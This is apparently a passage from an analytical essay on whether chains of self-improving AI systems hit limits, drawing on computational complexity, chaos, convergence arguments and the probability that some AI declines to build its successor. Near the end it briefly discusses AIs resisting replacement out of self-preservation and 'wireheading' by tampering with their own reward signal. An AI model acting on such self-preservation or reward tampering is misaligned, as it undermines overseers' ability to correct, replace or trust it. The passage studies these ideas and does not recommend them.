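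Benthall's limit on self-modification holds within his model, but the model is narrow. A chain of successors can include AIs that design chips and run experiments, and he sets no limit on how much data they could collect. He accepts that his argument against an intelligence explosion is not decisive.

In an online discussion, also titled *Don't Fear the Reaper*, one commenter objected that Benthall had only shown that self-improvement must stop somewhere, which most people already accepted. A limit far above human ability would not matter to the dispute, which depends on how hard further improvement is near the human level. Benthall's bounds give no figure for that difficulty.

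Another commenter argued that his account of prediction was incomplete, because it implied that people differ in intelligence only in their speed and their data. Much of the skill in prediction is finding good approximations when data and memory are scarce, and an AI might improve at this for a long time. An AI with access to the internet would also start with far more data than it could quickly process, so a shortage of data might not limit it.

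A third commenter counted about 30 aspects of an AI that it could improve, including its hardware, learning and architecture, and expected almost all of them to level off. But a fivefold gain in each would multiply to a total gain of nearly 10^21. Limited gains can therefore combine into a very large one, but only if they multiply. If one slow step holds up the whole process, improving the other 29 may add very little.

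### Problems with no room for improvement

Some abilities have clear ceilings. Computers have solved checkers and can play it perfectly, so no future AI can play it better. No AI can write a program that always determines whether any given program will stop, because Turing proved this impossible. Ord adds that even an ideal reasoner can lose a game whose starting position favours the other side.

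In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measurements 1,000 times as accurate extend a forecast by only about 20 days. More intelligence may therefore help little with tasks like forecasting the weather, even if it helps a lot elsewhere.

McDermott objected to Chalmers by pointing to problems that seem to require enormous computing power. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, and in P if a computer can also find the answer quickly. Most computer scientists believe P and NP are different. McDermott argued that, if they are, no method of creating AI is extendible in the way Chalmers needs.

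Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied that McDermott's definition of "extendible" was too demanding. It required each improved program to solve all the hardest problems in NP, up to a certain size, in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An intelligence explosion only requires a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans. McDermott agreed, though the reply didn't address his other criticisms of Chalmers.

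The limit can still be severe for exact answers. If the best method for a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, a computer 10^24 times as fast can increase n by only about 80 in the same time. But such a limit often applies only to the worst cases. Finding the shortest route through a set of places is one of the best-known hard problems, yet in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest.

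We also don't always know where these limits are. Under the exponential time hypothesis, the worst-case time needed to solve some problems in NP grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of this hypothesis. They also point out that the only way to know how good an approximation can be may be to find it and run it. They therefore think we can infer little from proven limits about whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing.

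Yampolskiy sketches an argument that would mean no AI in the chain could be more capable than the first. Suppose a program can't solve some problem but can rewrite itself into a program that can. The rewriting could then count as part of the original program's solution, so the original could solve the problem after all, which contradicts the assumption. Informally, an AI that could build a more intelligent one would already be as capable as the AI it built.

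This argument depends on ignoring time. Genewein and colleagues mention a similar puzzle about people, who could be said to match a superintelligence at any task by first building one. They avoid it by giving the human experts a fixed amount of time and fixed technology. By that standard, a builder can be much less capable than what it builds, so Yampolskiy's contradiction disappears.

### Whether all chains end at the same level

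If two companies start separate chains, their AIs might end up equally capable or even identical. Yampolskiy proposes a *convergence theory*, in which all AIs that keep improving themselves towards superintelligence arrive at the same software. If intelligence has an upper limit, he expects different chains to reach it by different routes. The AIs would then shorten their code to run faster, until they all found the smallest program with the highest possible ability, which would be similar to AIXI but practical.

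He names several cases in which the theory fails. The chains may never converge if intelligence has no limit. Several equally short programs may have the highest ability, or the AIs may specialise in different environments instead of being generally intelligent.

The step from speed to short code is also doubtful, because a short program can be extremely slow. There is also no general procedure for finding the shortest program that does a given job. Even two AIs with identical software would differ in ability if one had a single data centre and the other had the energy of a star.

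Ord's early stalls are a more basic problem for the theory, which assumes that every chain reaches the top wherever it starts. Ord also suggests that growing size or complexity might strain a system, which could stop it before it reached any kind of optimum.

Yampolskiy describes two ways this could happen. As an AI becomes more complex, it may need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself, so it could lose the ability to do so. Small errors that don't affect performance are also hard to detect, and they could build up over the generations until the AI malfunctions or misjudges its successors. Either problem could occur at different levels in different chains, so his convergence theory seems most plausible for AIs that have overcome such obstacles.

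### Whether a greater superintelligence is always to come

A chain can pass the threshold for superintelligence and still have most of its rise ahead of it. If the first gain is 10% and q is 0.99, the chain passes 100 times its starting level at generation 66, and its ceiling is about 136 times the level it has reached by then. By the 100-fold standard, later generations would be superintelligent compared with the first superintelligence.

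If q is 0.98, the first superintelligence arrives at generation 168, and all the later generations together can improve on it by less than 18%. In both cases every AI has a better successor, but the difference between early and late superintelligences resembles the difference between people and AI only in the first case.

Even if the limit is high, there is eventually little left to gain. With q = 0.99, no later AI will be twice as capable as generation 261, and after about 683 generations at most 1% improvement remains. A better AI would always be possible in this idealised chain, but eventually it might not be worth the cost of building. A real chain may also end, and Yampolskiy leaves open whether any AI can make infinitely many improvements.

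### Why an AI might not build its successor

Chalmers assumes that a system will use a capacity if it has enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances, so he divides the defeaters that can stop a chain into motivational and situational ones. A lack of motivation could end a chain at any level, however far below the limit set by physics or software.

Even a small chance of refusal at each generation can make a long chain likely to stop early. With gains of 10% per generation, a 100-fold rise takes 49 generations. If each AI independently has a 1% chance of declining to build its successor, the chance that all 49 go ahead is about 61%. If each has a 5% chance of declining, the chance that all 49 go ahead falls to about 8%.

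An endless chain requires every AI to be willing to build a better one, as well as able to. If each AI has the same nonzero chance of refusing, an endless chain has probability zero. For it to have any chance, the probability of refusal must shrink fast enough that its sum over all generations is finite. If the probability is 1% for the first AI and halves with each generation, the sum is 2%, so there is at least a 98% chance that no AI ever refuses.

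One reason to expect AIs to build better ones is that intelligence is useful for almost any goal. Bostrom argued on these grounds that AIs with very different goals would all try to become more intelligent. But Genewein and colleagues list self-preservation as useful for almost any goal too, and a successor might replace its builder. An AI that couldn't verify its successor's goals would have another reason not to build it.

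Some AIs might stop trying to improve. Yampolskiy expects self-improving AIs above a certain level to "wirehead", which means tampering with their own reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. He also describes a *procrastination paradox*, in which an AI may put off an improvement forever because, each day, making it the next day would be just as good.

People could also decide to stop the chain. Genewein and colleagues think that accidents or a public backlash might lead governments to slow AI development or cap AI capabilities, but that economic and military competition might override such limits.

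Competition also means that one AI's refusal need not end all progress. If ten chains each have an independent 8% chance of completing 49 generations, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 57%. But if all ten began with copies of the same model, the AIs might refuse for the same reason, and the extra chains would add little to the chance of success.
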